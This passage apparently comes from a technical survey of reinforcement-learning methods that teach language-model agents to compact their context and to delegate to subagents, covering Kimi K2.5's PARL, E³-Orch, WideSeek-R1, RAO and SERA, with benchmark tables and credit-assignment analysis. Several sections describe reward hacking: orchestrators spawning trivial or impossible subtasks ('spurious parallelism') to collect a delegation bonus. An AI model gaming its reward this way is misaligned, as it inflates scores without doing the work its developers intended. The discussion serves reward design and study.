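On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from practice at continuing from summaries, while on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, nearly all of it came from training the model to write the summaries. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning could make an agent worse at using summaries. After such training, the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified with compaction fell from 50.5% to 48.2%.

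*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) gives summaries a separate reward. A summary scores well if the model then behaves much as it would have with the history that the summary replaced. FoldAct's consistency loss makes nearly the same comparison, but RECAP also uses the result to reward the summary. The same model, given the longer context, acts as a teacher for the actions that follow the summary.

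With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token context, RECAP scored 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 58.2% for task reward alone and 63.8% for a trained agent with 128,000 tokens and no compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, the three scores were 51.1%, 46.8% and 55.5%. Without the teacher, the summary reward lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 56.7%, so the method needs both parts. A good summary can help by removing misleading text, but RECAP's extra reward favours copying the behaviour that the text produced, including mistakes, and only the task reward counteracts this.

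In *ECHO* (2026), the model selects up to eight earlier turns to carry forward instead of relying on a single running summary, and the harness automatically keeps the latest three. Because the model selects specific turns, training can assign credit to those turns.

### Compaction in released coding agents

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. Codex compacts the history automatically as a session nears the context limit, and OpenAI reports seeing the model work on a task for more than 24 hours. The description confirms that training covered compaction, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the reward or the method, so the model could have learned to summarise through imitation, reinforcement learning or both.

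*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model to summarise its working history. The harness stops Composer at a fixed length and prompts it to summarise, and the model continues from the summary. Cursor uses the same procedure during reinforcement learning and applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries.

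Cursor compared Composer's trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt, thousands of tokens long, that listed what a summary should contain. The prompted summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's averaged about 1,000, in response to little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and they halved the error that compaction caused on Cursor's internal benchmark. In this case, the model learned what to keep through training instead of relying on detailed written instructions. Shorter summaries aren't always better, though. In CompactionRL, summaries grew longer and more detailed as training improved the agent.

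Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL is also part of the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

### Is folding delegation?

Sun and colleagues describe context folding as a form of multi-agent system in which the main agent creates subagents as it needs them. The two are similar because the model in context folding also chooses a subtask, writes instructions for it, and later receives only the result. Training can therefore improve its decisions about when to split off work and what to report back.

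In context folding, a branch begins with the entire main history in its context. Unlike a subagent with a fresh context, it can read any constraint that its instructions leave out, so the model has little reason to learn to write complete instructions. Branches also run one at a time, so the agent saves no time through parallel work. The standard version of context folding is better understood as one agent managing its memory, with a structure borrowed from delegation.

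Compaction is closer to delegation in one respect. The model that continues has only the summary and perhaps a few recent steps, so the summary has to include everything else it needs. One of Composer's summaries, from a 170-turn attempt to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor, lists remaining problems for "the next assistant". But unlike a subagent, the model that continues takes over the whole task and doesn't report back to the model that wrote the summary.

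Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could run several branches at once, which is much closer to an orchestrator with subagents. It opened about 2.3 parallel branches on average and read 110 pages per question, compared with 80 for the version that ran one branch at a time. Their scores on BrowseComp-Plus were about the same, at 61.3% for the parallel version and 62.0% for the other. Sun and colleagues suspected that the questions didn't suit parallel work, and suggested testing parallel agents on broader tasks such as WideSearch.

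## How does a model learn to run many subagents at once?

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, which it released on 27 January 2026, to run many more subagents in parallel than the two or so branches in context folding. In a mode called Agent Swarm, K2.5 can start up to 100 subagents on one task. Moonshot calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the idea came from an employee who was trying to get Kimi to collect stock-market information every day. At the hundredth line of if-else code, she realised she was writing a multi-agent system by hand. The team then asked why a model couldn't decide for itself when to work in parallel and what to delegate.

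### The orchestrator's commands

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a harness in which the orchestrator has the same search, browsing and code tools as an ordinary K2.5 agent, plus two commands for delegation. The first, create_subagent, takes a name and a system prompt that sets out the subagent's role and limits. The second, assign_task, takes a subagent's name and a task description. It starts the subagent and returns a single message when the work is done.

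The orchestrator writes two texts for each new subagent, one describing its role and one describing its task. It can reuse a role for several tasks and assign many tasks in the same step. In the published settings, only the orchestrator can create subagents and assign tasks, so a swarm has only one level of subagents.

### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

PARL updates only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The training loss excludes everything the subagents write. The orchestrator receives a subagent's report as an observation, like a search result.

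Moonshot had two reasons for this choice. A single score for the final answer is a poor basis for updating many subagents at once. Training the orchestrator and subagents together could also be unstable, because the orchestrator would be learning to manage subagents whose abilities kept changing.

Even when the subagents are frozen, the orchestrator's decision to assign a sensible subtask gets a low score if the subagent fails. But a frozen subagent should fail at about the same rate throughout training, so the effect of bad luck averages out over many rollouts. The main exception is that Moonshot, to save computation, first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. An orchestrator that had learned how much a small model can handle would then have had to adjust.

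Moonshot trained K2.5 with subagents that ran on earlier checkpoints, but in its tests the subagents ran on K2.5. Other developers have since trained the delegating model and its subagents together, as in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026).

Even with frozen subagents, PARL needs a lot of computation. If the trainer samples eight rollouts for a question and each starts 20 subagents, that question requires 160 subagent runs. Moonshot's training software lets any task start other tasks and can manage up to 100,000 at once. It can also shift hardware between the orchestrator and the subagents as demand changes.

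The update is close to GRPO, but the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, and is not divided by the standard deviation. The trainer ignores any token whose probability has moved too far from its value in the earlier copy of the model that produced the rollout.

### The three parts of the reward

The reward for a rollout is

*r* = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf.

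The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, the second depends on how many of the assigned subtasks the subagents complete, and the last, *r*_perf, scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two terms count.

Moonshot added *r*_parallel to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself, one step at a time. This can happen even when delegation would eventually work better. A model that has just received the new commands will probably write poor task descriptions and misread the subagents' reports, so it may do better alone at first. If training rewarded only the outcome, the model would then delegate less, get less practice, and might never become good enough at delegation for it to improve its results.

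The second term addresses a problem that the first creates. If starting subagents earns a reward, the orchestrator can start many of them without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developers wanted.

The table below shows how the terms interact. Moonshot doesn't publish its weights or formulas for the two extra terms, so the numbers are invented. Both weights are 0.2, *r*_parallel is 1 if the orchestrator starts any subagents, and *r*_finish is the share of subtasks completed. The example assumes a model early in training that succeeds in 50% of attempts when it works alone and 40% when it really delegates.

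| What the orchestrator does | Outcome only | With *r*_parallel | With both extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegates real subtasks, 90% completed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Hands out impossible subtasks, then works alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hands out trivial subtasks, then works alone | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With only the outcome reward, the model earns more by working alone than by delegating, so it drifts towards working alone (serial collapse). Adding *r*_parallel makes real delegation earn more than working alone, but pretending to delegate earns even more. Adding *r*_finish makes real delegation earn more than handing out impossible subtasks.

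The last row shows a weakness in this design. A subagent that only has to look up today's date will complete its subtask, so a completion rate doesn't distinguish useful subtasks from trivial ones. Moonshot says that *r*_finish guides the model towards valid and effective decompositions. It might do this better than the example suggests if completion is judged strictly, but Moonshot doesn't explain how it judges completion.

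Both weights fall to zero during training, so by the end the model is optimised only for the result. This also removes the reward for trivial subtasks. In the example, the values in the last column gradually return to those in the first. Real delegation then increases the reward only if it produces more correct answers. If practice has raised the success rate of delegation from 40% to 70%, the model will keep delegating after the bonus has gone. If the rate is still 40%, the model will probably go back to working alone, which would be the right choice on that task.

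Zhang reads *r*_parallel as a reward for speedup over a serial baseline, but Moonshot's report calls it an "instantiation reward" and says that it encourages the orchestrator to start subagents. The report's description fits the other terms better, because starting useless subagents wouldn't earn a reward for measured speedup.

*Parason* (2026) includes a reward for speed. It trains a single model to split its reasoning into parallel branches, starting with imitation of parallel examples. The reward is mainly for correctness, but another term increases as the longest chain of tokens gets shorter relative to the total number generated. Moonshot encouraged speed in PARL by limiting how long a rollout may run, without adding such a term to the reward.

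### Counting critical steps

An ordinary step limit would discourage delegation, because it would count every step by every subagent. Moonshot limits critical steps instead, which are the steps on the longest chain of work that can't run at the same time. It divides a rollout into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The next stage begins when the slowest member of the group has finished. For a rollout with *T* stages,

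critical steps = the sum over *t* = 1 to *T* of [*S*_main(*t*) + maxᵢ *S*_sub,*i*(*t*)],

where *S*_main(*t*) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t* and *S*_sub,*i*(*t*) is the number taken by subagent *i*. If a stage has no subagents, the second part is zero.

A job might need 200 steps of work, plus one step to write the answer. The orchestrator uses another step to start a group of subagents.

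| Plan | Calculation | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator works alone | 200 + 1 | 201 |
| Ten subagents at once, 20 steps each | 1 + 20 + 1 | 22 |
| Ten subagents at once, one with 65 steps and nine with 15 | 1 + 65 + 1 | 67 |
| Ten subagents in turn, 20 steps each | 10 × (1 + 20) + 1 | 211 |
| One subagent does everything | 1 + 200 + 1 | 202 |

The second and third plans use the same number of subagents and the same total work, but the uneven split takes three times as long. Adding subagents to the uneven plan wouldn't help unless they took over some of the 65 steps. Delegating in sequence and the last plan are both slightly worse than not delegating at all. Moonshot's help page also counts the last plan as serial collapse, because the orchestrator has technically delegated but nothing runs in parallel.

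Both parallel plans would finish within a limit of 100 critical steps, but the other three would not. An unfinished job would normally earn no outcome reward, so the limit gives the model a reason to work in parallel even after λ₁ reaches zero. Moonshot's launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, describes the limit as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical.

The measure doesn't include cost. If all ten subagents ran the same 20-step search, the total would still be 22 critical steps, although nine-tenths of the work would be wasted. It also counts a quick search and a slow download as one step each. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, uses Moonshot's formula but also reports the price of the model calls, which makes duplicated work visible.

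### Tasks that favour parallel work

Moonshot also wrote synthetic training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some require a wide search across many independent sources, and others require a deep search, with several lines of reasoning that the model combines only at the end. Moonshot added tasks based on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files.

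The task prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel. The model's help page gives the example of a request for the weather in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The request doesn't mention subagents, but the three lookups are independent, so a model that runs them at the same time will finish sooner. Over many tasks of this kind, rollouts that divide the work should succeed more often.

The choice of tasks makes parallel work more likely to be useful, so the training shows that a model can learn to delegate when delegation usually helps. It is weaker evidence that the model learned when not to delegate. To teach that, the training set would also need many tasks on which subagents are a hindrance, and Moonshot doesn't give the proportions of the two kinds of task.

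The published tool description is less neutral than the task prompts. In it, Moonshot tells the orchestrator that it can "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance". The system prompt also includes a request for the highest efficiency. Moonshot used both texts in testing but doesn't say whether it used the same wording in training. If it did, some of the parallel behaviour began as a response to an instruction.

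One of Moonshot's demonstrations has the same problem. The user asked K2.5 to build a web page about a playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, using 24 hours of footage in 32 files. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per video, and later nine more to cut clips. The model's written reasoning refers to an instruction file, AGENTS.md, which contained a rule to use parallel subagents on any video over 25 megabytes, so the decision to delegate came from that rule rather than from a learned strategy.

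### Results

Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and its own Swarm Bench, which covers open-ended web research, batch downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words. The WideSearch figures are item-level F1 scores, which combine the share of an agent's table entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries it found, so they don't measure how many tables were complete.

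| Benchmark | One K2.5 agent | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Best other model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 77.9% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.2% |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | Claude Opus 4.5, 45.8% |

The BrowseComp gain of 17.8 points is the largest, but most of it doesn't require a swarm. The single agent had a 256,000-token context and no way to shorten its history, and Moonshot counted every question that overflowed the context as a failure. One K2.5 agent scored 74.9% with Discard-all, a crude fix in which the harness deletes the whole history once it gets too long. The swarm scored 3.5 points higher than that agent, a difference of about 44 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions, but each system was run only once.

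Moonshot views the swarm as a way to manage context. The swarm divides material among the subagents' separate histories, which Moonshot calls "context sharding". Moonshot reports that the swarm was more accurate than Discard-all on BrowseComp and took far fewer critical steps, which supports this view.

Moonshot doesn't report a WideSearch score for a single agent that manages its context. So some of the 6.3-point gain on WideSearch may also come from having more room for context, although deleting the whole history would be a poor way to fill in a large table. Still, the rows of a WideSearch table are independent, which suits a swarm, and Moonshot averaged the scores over four runs. The 16.7-point gain on Swarm Bench is harder to interpret because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work and outsiders can't run them.

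The two modes also had different prompts. The single agent's prompt described the problem as very difficult and included an instruction to confirm uncertain facts, while the swarm's prompt emphasised speed and planning. A research prompt can change a score considerably, as it did for the untrained agents in Sun and colleagues' folding experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using many agents.

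The swarm also had a much larger total budget. On BrowseComp, its orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent could take 100, so twenty subagents could make up to 2,000 tool calls. A fairer test of the swarm's answers would give one agent, or several independent agents, the same total number of tokens.

### How much time the swarm saved

Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a given WideSearch score, relative to a common baseline. A single agent took about 1.8 times the baseline to reach 30% and more than 7 times to reach 70%. The swarm took 0.6 and 1.6 times the baseline, so its advantage grew from a factor of 3 to a factor of 4.5 as the target rose. Moonshot calls the swarm's time nearly constant, but it more than doubled, though it grew much more slowly than the single agent's.

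It isn't clear whether these figures are measured times. The technical report labels them execution time. The launch post describes the same factors as a reduction in critical steps, and says this saves time by a factor of up to 4.5. Steps are only a rough guide to time, because subagents may have to wait for slow websites or a free chip. The post also mentions an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests, but doesn't identify the tasks.

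*SwarmBench* (2026) measures time more directly. It adds up the time taken by every model call and tool call in a run, then divides by the run's total elapsed time. If the calls add up to 60 minutes and the run takes 15, the gain is 4. The benchmark reports this separately from the average number of subagents running at once, because running more subagents doesn't necessarily make a run faster.

That ratio improves even when ten subagents repeat the same work, because they add a lot to the total delay and very little to the running time. Moonshot avoids this problem by comparing how quickly the two systems reach the same score. The best evidence would be Moonshot's comparison together with clock times and token counts for both systems.

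### What Moonshot left out

K2.5 meets the minimum standard for learned delegation because its orchestrator could choose whether to start subagents, and the reward changed the orchestrator's weights. Moonshot also published a graph in which accuracy on the training tasks and the average number of subagents working in parallel both rise during training.

The graph would be much more informative if it also showed the schedule for λ₁, but Moonshot gives neither the starting weights nor the rate at which they fell. If parallelism kept rising after the bonus disappeared, the model was presumably delegating because it helped with the tasks, but if most of the rise came while λ₁ was high, the model may have been delegating just to earn the bonus.

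It also doesn't report an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what changes, so nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each part contributed. The first reward term, the limit on critical steps and the choice of tasks all push the model towards parallel work, and perhaps the limit and the tasks would have been enough on their own. The second reward term might have done very little, because trivial subtasks could easily satisfy it.

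The benchmark scores compare the trained model with and without subagents, so they measure what the swarm mode adds, but not what PARL adds. Measuring PARL's effect would require testing a version of K2.5 from before PARL in the same harness with the same prompts. K2.5 had already been trained to imitate answers from earlier Kimi models and in-house experts, with an emphasis on precise tool calls. Moonshot doesn't say whether those answers included subcalls.

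Zhang concludes that the public account lacks the detail on the optimiser, data and ablations that researchers would need to reproduce PARL. The report does give the general training objective and name the optimiser, MuonClip, but it omits the settings, the number of tasks, and the sizes of the small and large subagents.

The largest omission for users is total cost, because the reward has no term for the number of tokens the swarm uses. Elsewhere in its reinforcement learning, Moonshot alternated between phases with and without a token budget. In a test on the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, this cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy, but Moonshot doesn't say whether it used such a budget for the swarm. The only public indication of cost is a warning on Moonshot's help page that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

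Like PARL, *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator while the models that carry out the work stay frozen. Training favours good results and well-formed, executable plans, and it penalises the cost of carrying out those plans. The penalty discourages calls that add little, which PARL's published reward doesn't do.

### Kimi K2.6 and K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, released on 20 April 2026, raises the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps to 300 and 4,000. The step limit applies to the whole swarm, so a run that reached both limits would average about 13 steps per subagent. A typical task may use far fewer subagents and steps. The release also included a preview of Claw Groups, which coordinates agents from different vendors. An orchestrator in such a group has to work with agents quite unlike the ones it trained with.

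The help page says that the K2.6 swarm uses PARL, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it changed in the training. The scores don't show whether the model became better at delegating. Verdent, a software vendor, cites Moonshot's model card for a BrowseComp score of 86.3% in swarm mode, 7.9 points above K2.5, and treats the gain as progress in the swarm specifically. But The Decoder reports 83.2% for K2.6 outside swarm mode, which is 8.3 points above K2.5 with Discard-all. If the single K2.6 agent managed its context in a similar way, it improved about as much as the swarm did, and a better underlying model could explain both gains.

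| Model | One agent on BrowseComp | Agent Swarm on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9%, with Discard-all | 78.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2%, with compaction | none in the launch results |

The help page lists very different BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for the swarm, but no step limit or other test settings. These scores may come from runs with a tight step limit, and they aren't comparable with those in the table.

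Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of 1 million tokens. A single K3 agent scores higher on BrowseComp than either earlier swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 91.2% when the harness compacts the history at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when the agent uses the full window without context management. Context management raised a single K2.5 agent's score by 14.3 points, but K3's by 0.8. Spreading material over a swarm's many contexts is therefore much less useful on this benchmark than it was in January, though it could still matter for tasks that don't fit in a million tokens.

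K3 now runs Moonshot's Agent Swarm product. The launch post describes one example, in which more than 20 subagents worked at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events, but it doesn't explain how K3 learned to manage them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks up to a million tokens long and doesn't mention subagents.

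## How is credit divided between the model that delegates and the models that do the work?

Suppose an orchestrator has to find out which of three towns had the most people in 1950, and it starts one subagent per town. The subagent for the smallest town misreads a census table and reports a number ten times too large. The orchestrator therefore names the wrong town, even though the other two subagents returned the right figures and splitting the question by town was sensible.

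An outcome reward shows only that the rollout failed. The trainer has to turn that reward into a training signal for each model instance, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. The table shows how several schemes would treat this rollout if half of the other attempts at the question had succeeded.

| Training scheme | Splitting by town | The two right subagents | The mistaken subagent |
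|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward, subagents frozen | Discouraged | No update | No update |
| Final reward shared by all instances | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Separate reward for each instance, from a reliable checker | Discouraged | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| Separate reward for each instance, from criteria the model wrote | Discouraged | Encouraged if they meet the criteria | Depends on whether the criteria catch the error |

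All four discourage the sensible split, at least in this rollout. The opposite mistake occurs when the team succeeds, because a shared reward reinforces a subagent that did nothing useful as much as the one that found the answer.

Such mistakes can average out over many rollouts, but Zhang argues that they do so less easily in long runs. Suppose a final score were the sum of *n* independent, equally important decisions. Each would account for 1/*n* of the variation in the score, which is 10% with ten decisions and less than 0.1% with 1,500. Real decisions aren't independent or equally important, and Zhang's argument is qualitative, with no rate or proof. Most of the academic methods in the survey were tested on runs of 10 to 100 steps, so their results may overstate how well the methods would divide credit in a run as long as Kimi K2.5's.

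*E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent and its subagents with one shared score. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO; Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that delegates to copies of itself and scores each copy separately. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (SERA; Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends RAO by having the model write the criteria for judging its own subagents.

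| System | Base model | Who is trained | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E³-Orch* | Qwen2.5-7B | Orchestrator only | Mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, research |
| WideSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B | Lead agent and subagents, with shared weights | Tables compiled from the web, factual questions |
| RAO | Qwen3-4B, or a 30-billion-parameter model for long documents | Every instance, with shared weights | A crafting game, long documents, web research |
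| SERA | Qwen3-4B | Every instance, with shared weights | A crafting game, coordination in a text-based world |

### Trying alternatives from the same point

PARL freezes the subagents, so there is no need to decide how to reward them. Some researchers similarly train only the root of a recursive language model. They still have to score the orchestrator's decisions fairly.

In *E³-Orch*, the orchestrator first sets an intermediate goal, called a milestone. It then writes a plan that lists the subtasks, their dependencies and the subagent for each one. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. When the results come back, the orchestrator sets another milestone or gives its answer.

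During training, the system samples several complete rollouts and picks some of their milestones and plans at random. For each one, it keeps the history up to that point, has the orchestrator write an alternative, and reruns the rest of the task. After several rounds, many decisions have more than one continuation.

In the census example, the milestone might be to collect the three population figures. If other plans for that milestone lead to the right answer, the milestone scores well despite the original failure. The failure is more likely to lower the plan's own score, because any later branch keeps the results from the plan's subagents, including the bad figure. The plan scores well only if a later step catches the error.

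Suppose a decision has *n* continuations and *k* of them succeed. Its performance reward is

*R* = 1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1),

where B is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in *n* attempts, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. No successes in four attempts gives 0.50, one gives 0.78, two give 0.92 and four give 0.996. One success in a single attempt gives 0.83, less than two successes in four, because a single attempt is weak evidence. The reward mainly separates decisions that sometimes work from decisions that never do.

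The cost reward compares the total cost after a decision with that of the alternatives tried from the same point. A third reward is 1 if a plan is well formed and runs, and 0 otherwise. The trainer normalises the three rewards separately before adding them, so that none dominates the sum.

The developers compared the system with eleven others that used the same subagent models and tools. It had the highest score on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA, for example, it scored 20.5% with 7-billion-parameter subagents, compared with 17.2% for the next best system.

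Their ablations test the credit scheme more directly. Each cell below gives the average score, then the subagents' cost-weighted output per task in thousands of tokens.

| Version | Mathematics | Household and shopping | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 (6.2) | 66.5 (3.3) | 14.2 (10.4) |
| Independent rollouts instead of branches | 48.8 (7.8) | 62.3 (4.4) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| Plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1 (6.5) | 63.2 (3.3) | 12.5 (10.9) |
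| No cost reward | 50.6 (11.3) | 65.1 (5.7) | 13.5 (12.9) |

Replacing the branches with independent rollouts lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points. Comparing alternatives from the same point therefore seems to help, but generating the branches adds work during training. Removing the cost reward affected scores less but increased token use by 24% to 82%.

*COLLATOR* (2026) assigns credit to smaller parts of a plan, such as a dependency, a role or the capacity given to an agent. It changes one part and runs the altered plan to measure the difference. On three tasks this added 0.79 to 1.24 points and cut the workers' token use by 10% to 32%. Both methods need extra runs, which would take a lot of compute in a swarm that takes thousands of steps.

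### One score for the whole team

Xu and colleagues' lead agent has only one tool, which starts up to ten subagents at a time. The subagents search the web and read pages. The lead agent and subagents have separate contexts but run on the same 4-billion-parameter model, so each update changes both.

Xu and colleagues base the reward mostly on the item-level F1 score of the final table. A valid format adds 0.1, opening at least one page adds 0.05, and an overlong answer subtracts up to 0.1. GRPO converts the total into an advantage and assigns it to every token from every agent. They kept the scheme simple because they worried that a more elaborate one would encourage reward hacking.

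One of the paper's two safeguards is to average the training loss over the agents in a rollout, so that a rollout with ten subagents counts no more than a rollout with one. The paper reports that without this averaging, a lead agent can fall into starting subagents repeatedly without improving the answer. The averaging also reduces the lead agent's share of the update from a half with one subagent to an eleventh with ten.

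The other safeguard filters out of training any agent that ran past its context or turn limit, provided the final answer has a valid format. A subagent that got stuck therefore earns no credit for the team's success. The filter doesn't exclude a subagent that finishes within its limits but returns a wrong figure or nothing useful.

The team trained the model on 20,000 synthetic table-building tasks mixed with ordinary research questions. They also trained a single-agent version on the same data. These are the item-level scores on WideSearch:

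| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 28.1% |
| Lead agent with subagents | 31.2% | 40.0% |

The trained team nearly matched DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that scored 41.3% working alone. But each completed only 0.4% of the tables without an error.

Training added 8.8 points for the team and 8.0 for the single agent, so much of the team's improvement may come from better searching. Adding subagents raised the score by about 11 or 12 points whether or not the model had been trained. The comparison supports using subagents on this kind of task but provides little evidence that training taught the model much about delegation.

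Xu and colleagues paired trained and untrained models to test each role separately. Using the trained model only as the lead agent or only for the subagents improved the item-level score by a similar amount, and using it for both worked best, so training had improved both roles. The experiment doesn't compare the shared reward with another way of dividing credit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't distinguish a lead agent's bad plan from a subagent's mistake.

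### A separate score for each instance

In RAO, any instance can write Python code that starts copies of itself, and those copies can start more, up to a depth limit. The reward for each instance is

*R* = *s* + λ × (average success of the subagents it started directly),

where *s* is its own success, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. The trainer then subtracts the average reward of the top-level orchestrators in the other rollouts for the same task. With no bonus, and an average of 0.5 in those rollouts, the two right subagents in the census example get +0.5 each, while the orchestrator and the mistaken subagent get −0.5.

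The model invents different subtasks in each rollout, so the trainer can't make the ideal comparison, between subagents that attempted the same subtask. Gandhi and colleagues instead compare each subagent with attempts at the whole task. If those attempts succeed 20% of the time, a successful subagent gets +0.8 and a failed one gets −0.2. If they succeed 90% of the time, the values are +0.1 and −0.9. The researchers prove that subtracting this success rate doesn't bias the update, though comparing more similar attempts might give a less noisy signal.

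They also give each level of the tree the same total weight in the update. Otherwise the many instances at the bottom could outweigh the few at the top.

The baseline in their main tests was a single agent, also trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Trained single agent | RAO |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all levels | 73% | 96% |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard level | 20% | 88% |
| Oolong-Real, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 |
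| DeepDive, 50 questions | 24% | 40% |

TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game in which making one item may require making several others first. Training used only its medium level. Oolong-Real has questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* sessions, and DeepDive has web research questions. Given up to 25 attempts at each TextCraft-Synth task, the single agent solved only 87% of the tasks at least once, so extra attempts alone didn't close the gap.

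These scores show the combined effect of recursive delegation and training for it. To isolate the effect of the credit scheme, Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions for 100 steps on the medium level of TextCraft-Synth.

| Reward for subagents | Equal weight for each level | No level weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Their own success | 89% | 75% |
| The orchestrator's reward | 79% | 61% |

This is the clearest evidence from the four systems that separate rewards help. They added 10 points with level weighting and 14 without it. Level weighting added more, 14 points with separate rewards and 18 without them. How much each instance counts can therefore matter as much as how the trainer scores it.

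TextCraft-Synth is an unusually favourable case because a program can check whether a subagent made the right items. GPT-5-mini judged the subagents on the transcript and web research tasks, which have no equivalent ablation. A judge that accepts a plausible but wrong census figure would reward the subagent that misread the table.

The bonus term can also encourage needless delegation. When the researchers rewarded the number of successful subagents instead of the share that succeeded, the model started many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40. Rewarding the share prevented this, though the model can still earn the full bonus by delegating one trivial subtask. In the main tests, the researchers used the bonus only for the transcripts, because the model already delegated enough on the other tasks. From the start of reinforcement learning, the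 model's prompt for TextCraft-Synth described delegation as "highly recommended".

### Criteria written by the model

RAO checks whether subagents completed their subtasks but not whether those subtasks were worth creating. It also needs a check for every instance, which takes a lot of compute when the checker is another language model. Lyu and colleagues designed SERA to address both problems, with separate rewards for solving tasks, dividing them and judging the results.

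Before a subagent starts, its parent writes a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The criteria are then frozen, so the parent can't adjust them to fit the result. When the subagent finishes, a separate call to the same model scores the result on each criterion from 0 to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, the subagent's reward is 0.9. An unfinished subtask gets 0.

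SERA rewards each delegation according to how much of the final work came from it. It measures this by counting the leaves of the delegation tree, which are the instances that started no subagents. If the whole task succeeds and a delegation led to four of the eight leaves, that delegation gets 0.5. If the task fails, every delegation gets 0.

Under this formula, an orchestrator that passes its entire task to one subagent gets the maximum reward of 1 for that delegation, because all the leaves are below that subagent. Three equal delegations get a third each. Dividing the work is still worthwhile if it makes success more likely, but the formula doesn't by itself favour useful division. Lyu and colleagues note a related limitation, that the formula treats all leaves as equally important.

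SERA uses the same weights to write the grading criteria and to do the work, so training both skills on the final result could raise the scores without improving the work. It therefore trains criteria writing separately. It runs the same subtask several times from a copy of the environment, and an outside checker labels each attempt as a success or failure. SERA then rewards the model for criteria that give successful attempts higher scores than failed ones. In each cycle, 16 updates train the model to solve tasks, two train it to divide them, and two train it to write criteria.

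Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, their own set of coordination problems in a shared text-based world. They averaged the scores over three random seeds.

| Version | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model that can delegate | 26.37% | 16.79% |
| RAO | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| Marks from untrained criteria | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Marks from trained criteria | 74.84% | 60.26% |
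| Trained criteria and the reward for dividing (full SERA) | 74.31% | 65.07% |

RAO's score isn't comparable with its earlier 96%, because this version of TextCraft-Synth has an additional, harder level and a lower depth limit. SERA improved on RAO by 5.38 and 13.14 points. On TextCraft-Synth, using marks from untrained criteria scored 3.33 points higher than RAO, and training the criteria added 2.58 points. On TextWorld-Sync, using marks from untrained criteria scored slightly lower than RAO, and training the criteria added 9.16 points.

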